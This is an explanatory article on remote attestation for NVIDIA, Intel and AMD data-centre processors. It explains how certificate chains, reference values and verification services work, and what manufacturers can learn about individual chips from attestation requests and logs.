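# Manufacturer-run chip attestation: who can identify and track individual processors

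## What is remote attestation, and who checks the proof?

Remote attestation is a procedure by which a device proves to a distant party what hardware it is and what firmware or software it runs. Phones, laptops and network routers can do it, and so can data-centre processors, including Intel's and AMD's central processors (CPUs) and the graphics processors (GPUs) that NVIDIA sells for artificial intelligence. On these processors, the proof usually relies on a per-device certificate, the manufacturer's signed statement that a given public key belongs to one particular chip. Checking the proof usually involves an online service that the manufacturer runs. Attestation gives customers good grounds to trust hardware they cannot inspect, and it also gives the manufacturer, and sometimes others, a way to recognise individual chips.

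Suppose a hospital rents a GPU server from a cloud company to train a diagnostic model on patient records. The records are stored encrypted on the server, and the hospital keeps the decryption key on its own premises. It will send the key only if the server proves that it is a genuine machine, in a protected mode, running software the hospital accepts. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes nearly the same case, in which a healthcare system refuses to send electronic records to a machine not known to be in a good state. Engineers usually cite the document as RFC 9334, and most of the field has adopted its vocabulary.

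### Confidential computing

Encryption protects data on a disk or a network, but a processor normally has to work on unencrypted data, which whoever controls the server can read from memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The processor sets aside a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose memory it encrypts with keys that the host's operating system and hypervisor (the software that divides one server among several customers) never hold. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on an Intel server with NVIDIA GPUs. The CPU protects a whole virtual machine, the GPU boots into its own confidential state, and encryption protects the links between CPU and GPU and among GPUs. The cloud company then can't read the hospital's records or the model's weights while the machine works on them.

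All of this happens in a building the hospital has never visited. The cloud company, or an intruder in its systems, could leave the protection switched off or run a program that imitates a protected machine, and the hospital would not notice over the network. Attestation has to show that the machine is real and its protection is on before the hospital sends the key.

### How the machine produces its proof

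The proof starts with a secret, or private, key that makes digital signatures. The matching public key lets anyone check the signatures but not forge them. NVIDIA fuses a unique identity key into each GPU, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the company's design. An attestation key belongs to a device and is set up by the manufacturer, unlike an ordinary login key, which belongs to the user who sets it up. Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues (2025) stress this difference in *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, an internet standard for the format of such proofs. The device's owner, which in the hospital's case is the cloud company, must often be unable to extract the key because the owner might want to forge a proof.

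Next the machine has to record what it is running. *Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (D'Onghia and Lioy, 2026) describes the usual method, measured boot. When the machine starts, each component computes a cryptographic hash of the next one before handing over control. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file (256 bits with the common SHA-256 function), and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different value. These hashes are called measurements. The first component is code in read-only memory that nobody can alter. An altered bootloader could misreport the operating system it loads, but the read-only code has already measured the bootloader, and that hash will reveal the change. Measured boot only keeps a record, so a machine with altered firmware may still start normally. Secure boot instead halts the machine when a component's signature fails.

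A signed list of measurements is still not enough, since the cloud company could save one from a day when the machine was in order and play it back later. The checker therefore opens with a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted, and the chip signs the measurements and the nonce together. In symbols, for measurements *m* and nonce *n*, the chip uses its private key *sk* to compute

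*s* = Sign(*sk*, *m* ‖ *n*)

where ‖ means "joined to". The checker then runs Verify(*pk*, *m* ‖ *n*, *s*) with the public key *pk*. The EAT standard requires at least 64 bits of randomness in the nonce, which gives some 18 billion billion possible values, far too many to stockpile answers for. What the nonce dates is the signature. The measurements may be much older, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, because the machine may have taken them at its last start, weeks before anyone asked.

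The signed statement this produces is called evidence. The simplest example in the EAT standard has five fields: the nonce, a permanent number unique to the device, a number for the manufacturer, the name of the software and its version. Evidence from a real GPU server is longer and comes from at least two chips. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that places the GPU's signed report inside a data field of the CPU's signed statement, so the CPU's signature covers both. Without some binding like this, a dishonest operator could present a good report from a GPU in another machine.

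### What the checker compares it with

A valid signature shows only that the signer held a particular private key. To confirm that the key is inside a real NVIDIA GPU, the checker follows a chain of certificates, each used to verify the one below it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* describes five. The attestation certificate covers the key that signs reports, and the device identity certificate above it is unique to that GPU. Above those are a provisioner certificate, a model certificate and NVIDIA's root certificate. The checker must already hold the root certificate, or at least have a reason to trust it, because no higher certificate can verify it. The GPU supplies the first two certificates, and NVIDIA's driver supplies the rest.

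The checker also needs reference values to compare the measurements against, because a hash alone doesn't show whether the firmware is sound. Reference values are the measurements that approved firmware and drivers should produce. NVIDIA publishes them for the GPU and calls them "golden" measurements. The hospital can work out the values for the programs it loads into its own virtual machine. The checker can test whether a measurement equals a reference value, appears in a list or falls within a range. Firmware missing from the list fails, even if it is harmless, unless the checker's policy makes an exception.

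Revocation means declaring a key or certificate no longer valid. If a thief extracts the private key from a GPU, any report forged with that key will pass verification and chain up to the genuine root. The only defence is for the manufacturer to revoke the certificate and for checkers to find out. A checker can periodically download a list of revoked certificates or ask about a single certificate when it is used. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, a guide to the fields in its attestation results, lists four states for a certificate: valid, expired, invalid and revoked.

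If the signature, the chain, the measurements and the revocation status are all in order, the hospital sends the key, and the server can start decrypting records.

### Who holds which role

RFC 9334 gives names to the parties in remote attestation. It is an informational document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards. Informational documents are not standards, but the EAT standard builds on this one.

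| Role | Task | In the hospital's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The rented server, with its CPU and GPU |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's keys and its ability to measure and sign | Intel or AMD for the CPU, NVIDIA for the GPU |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The chip makers for their firmware, the hospital for its own software |
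| Verifier | Checks the evidence and reports whether it passes | A chip maker's online service, or software that the hospital or a third party runs |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The hospital's key server |

One organisation can hold several roles. RFC 9334 describes the endorser as "typically" a manufacturer but allows for an owner who endorses only its own machines. On NVIDIA, Intel and AMD data-centre chips, the manufacturer is always an endorser because the certificate chain ends at the manufacturer's root. A customer can add further checks but cannot replace that root.

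Parties other than the chip maker can act as the verifier, since checking a signature takes no secret and open-source verifiers exist. Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) explain in *TrustMee* that verification is still laborious because each platform has its own evidence format and needs separate verifier code, which often comes from the chip maker anyway. Many customers use an online verification service, which checks the evidence for them. NVIDIA runs one and also provides software for checking locally, according to its *Architecture Overview*. Intel runs another, which passes any GPU evidence on to NVIDIA's. A hospital that uses either service for its GPU therefore relies on NVIDIA to vouch for the GPU's key, publish the firmware values and judge whether the GPU's evidence passes.

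Evidence can reach a separate verifier in two ways. In the "background-check" model, the server sends its evidence to the hospital, which forwards it to the verifier and gets back a signed result. In the "passport" model, the server sends its evidence directly to the verifier, gets back the signed result and passes it to the hospital. The passport model can keep the raw evidence from the hospital, but the verifier receives all of it in both models. The hospital can also run the verifier itself, on the same computer as its key server.

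### Identification, linkability and anonymity

In principle, it is possible to prove that a chip is genuine without revealing which chip it is. Identification means tying a piece of evidence to one chip, for instance by its serial number. Linkability is the ability to tell that two pieces of evidence came from the same chip, even if nobody knows its serial number or owner. Anonymity means that an observer can tell only that the chip is one of *N*. These definitions are adapted from *Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2013), which defines the terms for people and calls the group of *N* the "anonymity set".

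Say the hospital rents a server on Monday and again on Thursday, and the evidence contains the same GPU public key both times. The hospital can tell that both sessions used the same GPU, which links them, but it may not know the chip's serial number or who bought it. NVIDIA issued the certificate for that key and can look up the chip if it has kept its factory records. So the same evidence may identify the chip to one reader but only let another link sessions.

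Anonymity is a matter of degree. If all *N* chips are equally likely, the chance of guessing the right one is 1/*N*, but other details in the evidence shrink *N* quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100,000 GPUs of a certain model and 50 of them run an unusual firmware version. Evidence that shows the version leaves an anonymity set of 50. The verifier's result can have the same effect. Ounsworth and Tschofenig (2026) warn in *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS*, a working draft that extends RFC 9334, that the issuer, time of issue and period of validity may together form a fingerprint even if no field looks like an identifier. Linkability also reduces anonymity over time, because a single session from a known address can reveal the chip behind every session linked to it.

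Lundblade and colleagues suggest that a device could compute a separate number for each relying party by hashing its permanent number together with that party's identity. A hospital would then see the same number on every visit, but a bank would see a different one, so the two could not use these numbers to match their records. This works only if nothing else in the evidence stays constant. If the chip signed the evidence under its usual per-device certificate, for example, the hospital and the bank could still match their records.

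Some relying parties want to identify the individual device. In an example from RFC 9334, a company may want to admit only the laptops it owns to its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. It is less clear what the hospital wants. Any genuine GPU in the right state would seem to be enough, but the hospital may well prefer a chip it knows is in a guarded building, because physical possession of a machine makes further attacks possible.

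### The observer problem and the identifier problem

The observer problem is that someone may monitor the checks. It arises whenever evidence goes to an online service, because the operator can record the chip, the time and the network address behind the request. It can arise even when the hospital runs its own verifier, because that verifier may still ask the manufacturer whether a certificate is still good. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* shows that requests to its live status service identify the certificate being checked. Encryption protects the evidence from eavesdroppers but not from the verifier, which has to read the evidence to judge it. RFC 9334 allows an attester to require the verifier to authenticate itself before receiving anything sensitive. In the June 2026 version of the privacy draft, Ounsworth, Tschofenig and Lehmann (2026) argue that this is inadequate and that the architecture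 addresses the possibility of a malicious verifier only in passing. Their proposals would let designers limit and audit what the verifier learns, though they accept that some disclosure to it is generally unavoidable.

The evidence itself contains information that identifies the chip, and deleting the serial-number field doesn't remove all of it. Ounsworth and colleagues list less obvious identifiers, including certificate serial numbers and the public keys that manufacturers certify in the factory. Anyone with a copy of the evidence, whether the hospital, an auditor or a thief with the server logs, can match it against other copies months later, even if nobody was watching at the time.

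Hiding the check from the manufacturer and hiding the chip's identity require separate fixes. The hospital could download the reference values and a revocation list and do all the checking on its own premises. NVIDIA would then not see the check, but the per-device certificate would still be in the hospital's logs, and another customer of the same cloud company could compare logs with the hospital and find that both had used the same GPU. Alternatively, the chip could sign with a group signature, which shows that the signer is one of *N* chips without showing which one. But if the hospital still sent the evidence to the manufacturer's service, the service would learn that this hospital had checked a GPU at that time. If the request came from the server itself, the network address might also point to a site with only a handful of GPUs of that model.

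## How do NVIDIA, Intel and AMD verify their chips?

A customer can now verify an Intel or AMD processor without contacting the maker during the check, and can verify an NVIDIA GPU without sending its evidence to NVIDIA. Under Intel's earlier anonymous scheme, every attestation passed through an online service that Intel has since discontinued.

To verify a chip, the customer needs data, known to engineers as "collateral", that only the maker can sign, such as certificates, reference values and revocation lists. The maker may have supplied it months before the check, and may have given it to the cloud company rather than the customer. The three makers differ in how long the data stays valid and in whether a request for it identifies a specific chip.

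### An NVIDIA GPU's key and certificates

NVIDIA has not published a full specification of its design. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reconstructs much of it from intercepted traffic between NVIDIA's software and an H100, a widely used data-centre GPU. The paper reports that only a small security processor called SEC2 can read the device identity key, which is unique to each chip and fused into it by NVIDIA. It is less clear which component produces the attestation report, since NVIDIA's patents name SEC2 and an NVIDIA talk named a different processor. Both are inside the protected part of the chip, so the uncertainty makes little difference to security.

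The GPU signs reports with an attestation key, which it derives from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware. The device identity key signs the certificate for the attestation key, not the reports themselves. Changing the firmware should therefore change the attestation key but not the identity certificate above it. The identity is also practically permanent. Intel (2026) has published a sample result for two of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs in which the certificates expire on 31 December 9999, so revocation is the only way to retire those GPUs' identities.

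The check then runs as follows:

1. The verifier collects the five certificates from the GPU and the driver. It replaces the root certificate with its own stored copy, because an altered driver could supply a false one.
2. It checks the signature on each certificate and asks NVIDIA's certificate-status service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them.
3. It requests the attestation report and checks the signature. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A separate block names the driver version and the version of the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU.
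4. It fetches the reference files for those two versions from NVIDIA's reference-value service, checks NVIDIA's signature on the files and compares the hashes.
5. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU into its "ready" state and start work.

The verifier can run inside the rented virtual machine. The cloud company could try to tamper with it there, but the CPU's evidence can cover the software in the virtual machine, so the hospital can use that evidence to find out whether anyone has altered the verifier.

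### Reference values and certificate status

A request for reference values names a product and a firmware version. *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API*, a wiki page from the Internet Engineering Task Force, lists, among others, a file for driver version 535.104.05 on the GH100, the chip inside the H100. Every such GPU with that driver needs the same file, so NVIDIA can't tell from the request which GPU the hospital is checking. The hospital can also save the files and reuse them, and NVIDIA's *Configuration Guide* explains how to store them on disk. The hospital then needs new files only when it accepts a new driver or firmware version.

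By contrast, each status request to NVIDIA's service, which uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), includes the serial number of the certificate being checked. NVIDIA signs the response, which gives the certificate's status as "good", "revoked" or "unknown" and a time by which to expect a newer response. In an example in NVIDIA's API documentation, dated 11 September 2024, the next update is set for exactly 24 hours after the response. The certificate in that example appears to be for signing reference values, so responses about a GPU's own certificate may last for a different period.

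The hospital can reuse an answer because the cache in NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* keeps it until the next-update time or the customer's own time limit, whichever comes first. A verifier could therefore check the same GPU a thousand times in a day and call NVIDIA only once. If the verifier puts a nonce in the status request to make sure the answer is new, it has to call NVIDIA every time, because an old answer can't match a new nonce.

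If answers about GPU certificates also last a day, a site that checks 1,000 GPUs every day would make at least 365,000 status requests a year, each about a certificate that belongs to a single GPU. If the site could instead download a daily list of all revoked GPU certificates, it would make 365 requests a year, and none of them would identify a chip. NVIDIA already publishes such lists for some of its certificates. The IETF page reproduces the certificate that signs reference values for NVIDIA's ConnectX-7 network card, and that certificate gives the addresses of both a revocation list and the OCSP service. NVIDIA's tools for checking GPUs, however, use OCSP.

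NVIDIA also uses revocation to mark pre-release drivers, giving their reference files a status called "certificate hold". According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, a log of changes to its remote service, GPUs with such drivers used to pass. Since December 2024 they have failed unless the request explicitly allows them, so a GPU could start failing even though nothing about it had changed.

### NVIDIA-run, mixed and customer-run checking

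NVIDIA's cloud service, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), opened in July 2023 with support for the H100 and added Blackwell GPUs in January 2025. The customer's software collects evidence from the GPU and sends it to NRAS, which checks it and returns a signed result token in the EAT format. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the service, NRAS runs in an attested enclave. This should make it hard for an intruder to tamper with the checks. Each check requires a live connection to NRAS and gives NVIDIA the complete evidence, including the certificates that identify the GPU.

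In Intel's sample, the response contains a single pass or fail for the whole request and a record for each GPU. Each record gives the nonce, the model, the driver and firmware versions, the state of the certificates and whether the measurements matched. It also contains a 48-digit number for that GPU. The hospital's key server checks NVIDIA's signature on the token, confirms the nonce and applies its own policy, which may, for example, require a recent driver even if NVIDIA would pass an older one.

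NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes the mixed arrangement, in which software on the customer's side compares the measurements and contacts NVIDIA only for reference values and certificate status. NVIDIA no longer receives the report. The verifier doesn't need to contact NVIDIA during the check if the customer has saved the reference files and a certificate status response that is still valid. NVIDIA's *Integration Options* lists "zero network dependencies after setup" for local checking but also rates its network dependency as "medium". The "medium" rating is more accurate because the status responses expire.

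Large customers can install Trust Outpost, which verifies chips entirely on their own premises and keeps copies of the reference values and status answers. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* recommends it for organisations with strict rules about where data may go and for air-gapped systems, which have no internet connection. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA and, according to NVIDIA's *Trust Outpost (Optional)*, an attestation subscription and a service key, which the software uses to log in to NVIDIA's attestation services. They therefore still depend on NVIDIA for the right to use the verifier and for fresh data.

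NVIDIA now makes a weaker claim about how independent Trust Outpost makes the customer. The 2025 version of NVIDIA's *Integration Options* listed Trust Outpost's network dependency as "none", and the current version lists it as "low". A site with no connection would presumably have to carry in new status answers by hand or accept old ones.

NVIDIA clearly prefers its hosted service, as the title *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* shows. The service spares customers the work of keeping a verifier up to date, and an out-of-date or badly configured verifier is a real risk. But it also gives NVIDIA a larger role in verification, and a hospital that worries about depending on the company might well rank the options differently.

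Operators who keep the default settings will probably also end up with NVIDIA-run checking. A common way to release keys to a protected machine is Trustee, an open-source program that checks evidence and hands out secrets. NVIDIA's *Attestation*, part of its guide to running software in protected containers, tells operators to follow Trustee's standard instructions, which set it up to send GPU evidence to NRAS.

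NVIDIA announced that from 15 August 2025 customers would need an API key, a password for software, to use NRAS, the reference-value service and the status service. Requests without a key would still work, but limits would make them much slower. This seems not to have changed, since Intel's documentation of June 2026 lists the key as optional, with throttling and possible interruptions for those without one. Customers get a key by opening an NVIDIA account, so requests that include one come from a known account, whereas earlier requests showed only a network address. Research and development use is free, but a company that builds the services into a paid product needs a commercial licence.

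NVIDIA also replaced the Python attestation tools that customers had used with an open-source C++ kit, releasing version 1.0.0 in January 2026 and version 1.2.0 in March. Customers can still choose between local and remote checking, and local checking still uses OCSP.

### Intel's platform certificates

Intel's server processors have two forms of confidential computing. Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protects part of a program, and Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protects a whole virtual machine. Both use a set of tools called Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP). Intel calls the evidence a "quote".

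Intel's attestation identifies a platform, which may be a server with more than one processor. Each platform has a provisioning certification key (PCK) and a platform provisioning identifier (PPID), a number that stays the same when the firmware changes. In Xeon servers with several processors, the processors share a set of root keys, which the owner registers with Intel during setup through a service described in Intel's *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation*. Intel signs a certificate for the PCK. The PCK certifies the key that signs quotes, much as NVIDIA's identity key certifies its attestation key.

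The data centre's owner obtains the PCK certificate when it installs the server. Intel supplies a program that runs on each machine and collects the information needed to find that machine's certificate. The owner sends this information to Intel's Provisioning Certification Service, gets the certificate back and stores it in a local cache. Requesting a PCK certificate requires an API key, so Intel can tell which account asked about which platform. Anyone can download the other data, including revocation lists and information about current firmware versions, without a key.

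Intel's sample caching software can fill the cache in three ways. It can queue the identifiers until an administrator uses a tool to send them to Intel and retrieve the certificates, which suits a network without internet access. It can contact Intel automatically as each new server joins. Or it can fetch the data when a server first produces a quote or a verifier first checks one, but then an outage at Intel may delay the check. The first two methods don't require contacting Intel during attestation.

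Customers can run the check wherever they like. Intel publishes the code for a verification library that runs on machines with or without SGX, and customers may write their own. The library checks the quote's signature, follows the certificates up to Intel's root and compares the platform's firmware version with Intel's published data. If the hospital runs the library itself, Intel does not receive the quote or learn that the check took place.

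The hospital does have to renew the shared data. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for TDX, says the revocation lists, firmware information and related files expire 30 days after download. Unlike NVIDIA's status answers, these files cover many machines, and requests for them do not name a platform. A customer that downloads them every 30 days makes 12 or 13 rounds of requests a year, whether it checks one server or 10,000.

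The longer interval means that if Intel revokes a certificate the day after the hospital refreshes its files, the hospital may go on accepting forged quotes for another 29 days. With a one-day status answer like the one in NVIDIA's example, it would stop accepting them much sooner. The hospital can refresh Intel's files more often than required with little loss of privacy, since those requests don't identify a platform.

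Customers who don't want to run a verifier can use Intel Trust Authority, an online service that checks the quote and returns a signed token. The service is free, with optional paid support, and Intel presents it as a neutral third party. It is independent of the cloud companies, which matters to a hospital that doesn't want its cloud company to verify itself, but not of Intel, which made the processor, signed its certificate and receives every check sent to the service.

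### AMD's chip keys and key service

AMD's counterpart to TDX is SEV-SNP, which encrypts a virtual machine's memory and lets the processor sign evidence about the machine. The signing key is normally a versioned chip endorsement key (VCEK). AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) defines this as a key unique to one chip running one particular combination of firmware versions. After a firmware update, the same chip signs with a new VCEK and needs a new certificate. Comparing the public keys alone would not show that they belong to the same chip, but each certificate contains the chip's permanent hardware ID. This ID is 64 bytes long on Milan, Genoa and Siena server processors, and a random 8-byte number on the newer Turin processors.

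AMD distributes the certificates through an online Key Distribution System. To get one, the customer's software requests a web address that contains the product name, the chip's hardware ID and the firmware version numbers. Another page on the IETF wiki gives an example from 16 April 2025, in which the address for a single Milan chip includes a 128-digit hexadecimal ID. AMD's server replied with a certificate dated 15 April 2025 and valid until 15 April 2032. AMD dates its certificates a day early so that a customer whose clock runs slow doesn't reject them.

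AMD creates each certificate when a request arrives and does not keep a copy. The service has no function for listing chips, so an outsider has to know a chip's ID to request its certificate. Encryption hides the ID from anyone listening on the network, but AMD can read it because the server needs it to produce the right certificate.

However, one request can be enough for years, because the certificate is valid for seven years and the customer can store it locally. The customer needs to make a second request only when the firmware changes, and perhaps not even then, because AMD lets customers download certificates for firmware versions it has not yet released. This allows them to install an urgent security update without waiting for new certificates. There must be some limit, since the same specification lists an error for version numbers above the latest one. The service may also reject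 clients that repeat an identical request within ten seconds, which gives them another reason to keep a copy.

To check an AMD processor, the hospital needs the evidence, the VCEK certificate, the intermediate certificate above it and AMD's root certificate for that product. It confirms that the VCEK signed the evidence, then compares the firmware versions in the evidence with those in the VCEK certificate. It checks the software in the virtual machine against its own reference values. AMD publishes a revocation list for each product, which the hospital can download without naming a chip. The key service supplies certificates and revocation lists but does not check evidence, so AMD does not learn from it whether a server passed.

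AMD often doesn't learn who was checking, either. The cloud company can fetch the certificates for all its processors when it installs them and pass them to its customers. AMD then has a record of a request from the cloud company, possibly years old, and none from the hospital. But if the hospital requests the certificate directly from the key service the first time it rents a server, AMD receives the chip's ID from the hospital's network address.

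AMD has an alternative for cloud providers that would rather not expose chip IDs in certificates. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) describes a key unique to a cloud provider and a firmware version. AMD derives the key from a secret seed that differs for each provider and product, and the provider obtains the key from AMD's key system. A VLEK certificate contains the provider's name where a VCEK certificate has the chip's hardware ID. The document covers Milan and Genoa.

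Suppose a provider has 50,000 Genoa processors with the same firmware. A customer who receives a VLEK certificate learns that the machine is one of those 50,000 and belongs to that provider, but not which machine it is, although other fields in the evidence might reveal that. A stolen VCEK affects only one chip, but a thief who extracts a VLEK from one processor can forge evidence for any of the 50,000, and if AMD revokes the VLEK, all of them will need a new key.

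### Servers with both a CPU and a GPU

A hospital that rents a GPU server has to check both the CPU and the GPU. The GPU can't provide confidential computing alone, because a protected virtual machine on the CPU holds the data before it reaches the GPU and sets up the encrypted connection between them. If an intruder controls the virtual machine, a valid report from the GPU doesn't protect the data. Intel Trust Authority can check a GPU without its CPU, but Intel warns in its documentation that this is not a complete confidential computing solution.

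For a joint check, the customer's software collects the CPU's quote and evidence from up to eight NVIDIA GPUs and sends them to Trust Authority. Intel verifies the quote and forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS. NVIDIA returns a signed token, and Intel checks the signature and includes the token's contents in its own token. The hospital receives only Intel's token, but both manufacturers have taken part in the decision and received the GPU evidence.

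The joint check also fails if either service fails. If NRAS is down or too slow, Trust Authority returns an error instead of a token, even if nothing is wrong with the CPU. The nonce can also expire during a long delay, and the customer then has to start again. Intel advises customers to build automatic retries into their software.

According to the June 2026 documentation, Trust Authority can now reduce this dependence by checking GPU evidence with a local verifier instead of calling NRAS. The verifier runs within Intel's service, so the hospital still sends everything to Intel. The verifier also still needs reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. With this option, NVIDIA no longer receives the full report, but it can still learn from the status requests that someone is checking a particular GPU. Intel says it is still improving the new option's error handling.

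Other software combines the results differently. Trustee, for example, can collect evidence from both the GPU and an AMD or Intel processor and apply the customer's own policy to both. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal, 2026), an early draft, proposes a standard format for a single result covering an Intel TDX machine and its NVIDIA GPUs on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. This would let a key server confirm that the parts belong together before it releases any keys. A common format would not change who supplies the underlying certificates.

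NVIDIA's reference design for such servers lets the operator give the machines access to collateral from either NVIDIA's online source or a local cache, according to *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, a checklist for companies that build the servers. The operator must also test that the system refuses to release keys when the collateral has expired. A server with a local cache can therefore work through an outage at NVIDIA until its cached collateral expires.

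### Which checks need a live call

In the table, "offline" means that the checker doesn't need to connect to the maker during the check. In every case, the maker has to supply signed data beforehand.

| Method | Identifier | Who issues it | Whom the checker or operator contacts | When | Can the check run offline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, through NRAS | Device identity certificate | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | At every check | No |
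| NVIDIA, local verifier | Device identity certificate | NVIDIA | NVIDIA's reference-value and status services | For each new driver or firmware version, and whenever a status answer runs out | Yes, until the status answer runs out |
| NVIDIA, Trust Outpost | Device identity certificate | NVIDIA | The customer's own installation, which gets its data from NVIDIA | When the stored data needs renewal | Yes, until the stored data runs out |
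| Intel, DCAP with a local cache | PPID and PCK certificate | Intel | Intel's Provisioning Certification Service | At installation, then at least every 30 days for the shared files | Yes, for up to 30 days at a time |
| Intel Trust Authority, CPU and GPU | PCK certificate and the GPU's device identity certificate | Intel and NVIDIA | Intel, which contacts NVIDIA | At every check | No |
| AMD, VCEK | Hardware ID and VCEK certificate | AMD | AMD's key service | Once for each chip and firmware version, plus updates to the revocation list | Yes, with stored certificates |
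| AMD, VLEK | The cloud provider's name and VLEK certificate | AMD, to the cloud provider | The provider for the VLEK certificate, AMD for the certificates above it and the revocation list | For each new firmware version, plus updates to the revocation list | Yes, with stored certificates |

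## What can be learned from attestation records?

An attestation record can show which chip someone checked, when, from which network address, and what firmware the chip was running. It does not contain the data or the AI model on the machine. Anyone who keeps such records for months can try to follow a chip from place to place and from owner to owner, but this takes a lot of guesswork.

### The contents of a record

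A result from NVIDIA lists the GPU's identifier, model, and driver and firmware versions, and shows whether its debugging functions are on. An optional field covers the interfaces that connect the GPU to NVSwitches, the chips that link GPUs to one another. No field describes the program on the GPU, let alone a model's weights or the hospital's patient records, which are still encrypted when the machine produces its evidence.

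AMD's evidence reveals more about the software. According to AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), a report contains the chip's ID, several firmware versions, 512 bits that the virtual machine can set to any value (usually a nonce), and a 384-bit hash of the machine's contents at launch. Nobody can recover the software from the hash, but an observer who has a copy of the same software can compute its hash and look for a match. The report may therefore reveal that a machine started a well-known public image.

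In practice the hash often reveals less. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025) compared confidential computing at the three largest cloud companies in *SoK*. They found that the launch hash on AWS, Amazon's cloud, covers only the virtual firmware, so customers with the same firmware have the same hash whatever they run. Azure's confidential containers add a hash of the customer's policy, which fixes the container images, commands and settings. An observer would have to guess the whole policy exactly to recognise the workload.

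### Anonymity in bits

An observer needs log₂ *N* bits of information to identify one chip among *N* equally likely ones, or about 16.6 bits for 100,000 GPUs. A clue that narrows the candidates to *n* chips provides log₂(*N*/*n*) of those bits, leaving log₂ *n*.

Suppose again that 50 of the 100,000 GPUs run an unusual firmware version. Seeing that version gives the observer about 11 bits and leaves 5.6 bits needed to single out one GPU. If the network address then points to a country with a twentieth of all the GPUs, and the unusual firmware is as common there as elsewhere, the observer gains another 4.3 bits and narrows the candidates to two or three GPUs.

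A unique certificate leaves only one candidate chip, so the remaining anonymity is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Shorter identifiers would hardly help, because even AMD's newer 64-bit chip IDs are long enough to give every chip its own number.

The certificate identifies the chip but not its owner. To find the owner, the observer needs other information, such as a customer account, a sales record or a network address.

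### The manufacturers' logs

NVIDIA is the most explicit of the three makers about what it collects. It says in the privacy notice for NRAS, its remote attestation service, that it collects IP addresses (the network addresses that requests come from) and information about the GPU, including its unique identity and the certificates that identify it. NVIDIA uses the data to provide the service and for security, debugging and troubleshooting. It promises that the data "will be deleted when it is no longer needed for these purposes".

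That promise sets no fixed period, and a company can easily argue that it needs to keep old logs for security. The notice also doesn't mention disclosure to governments. The notice is good evidence that NVIDIA collects the data, but not that NVIDIA traces the history of individual GPUs. NVIDIA could do so for as long as it keeps the records, because the same certificate appears each time someone checks the same GPU.

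The notice covers NRAS only, not the certificate-status requests that customers' own verifiers send to NVIDIA.

Intel explains what it stores about platforms but not what it logs about requests. A request for a single platform certificate reveals the platform's identity, its firmware security versions and the customer's account. If the owner of a server with several processors registers it directly, Intel keeps the server's root keys. If the owner instead sends the registration data along with a certificate request, Intel discards the root keys once it has derived the certification key but keeps what it calls "standard platform metadata". Intel's guide to the service does not define that metadata or give a retention period for it. Intel attaches a random ID to each response for troubleshooting, which suggests that its staff can look up individual requests for at least a while.

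AMD doesn't mention logging in the specification for its key service. The service limits repeated requests, so the server must keep a record of them for at least a few seconds. Ordinary web-server software also records the web addresses that customers request, which here include the chip's ID, unless the operator turns this off, as AMD may well do.

The network address in AMD's records may not show where the chip is. In *amd kds.rs*, a file from an open-source software library, the checking program takes the chip ID from the report and sends it to AMD in its own request. If a hospital in Lyon checks a processor in Oregon this way, AMD sees an address in Lyon.

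The maker often sees nothing when a chip is checked. *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, describes a call that gives an AMD virtual machine its report together with certificates from the host, so nobody has to ask AMD for them. Microsoft keeps Intel's certificates and related files inside Azure to depend less on outside services, which also means that Intel doesn't see individual checks. Azure's attestation service even ignores the date by which Intel's files are due for renewal.

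### Reading a log: an invented example

Suppose that for each request, a verification service records the date, customer account, network address and GPU identifier, and looks up the country where the address is registered. The six lines below are invented examples of these records.

| Date | Account | Network address | Country | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Alder | Address 1 | Ireland | A |
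| 5 March | Birch | Address 2 | Germany | B |
| 20 March | Birch | Address 3 | Poland | B |
| 4 April | Birch | Address 3 | Poland | A |
| 21 April | Birch | Address 3 | Poland | C |
| 30 April | Birch | Address 3 | Poland | B |

The obvious reading, all of which could be wrong, is that Birch moved GPU B from Germany to Poland in March, bought GPU A from Alder by early April, and had a cluster of three GPUs in Poland by 21 April.

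The apparent resale of GPU A may have been two rentals. The account belongs to whoever requests the check, which on rented hardware is usually the tenant. If Alder and Birch are both customers of the same cloud company, GPU A may have had one owner throughout.

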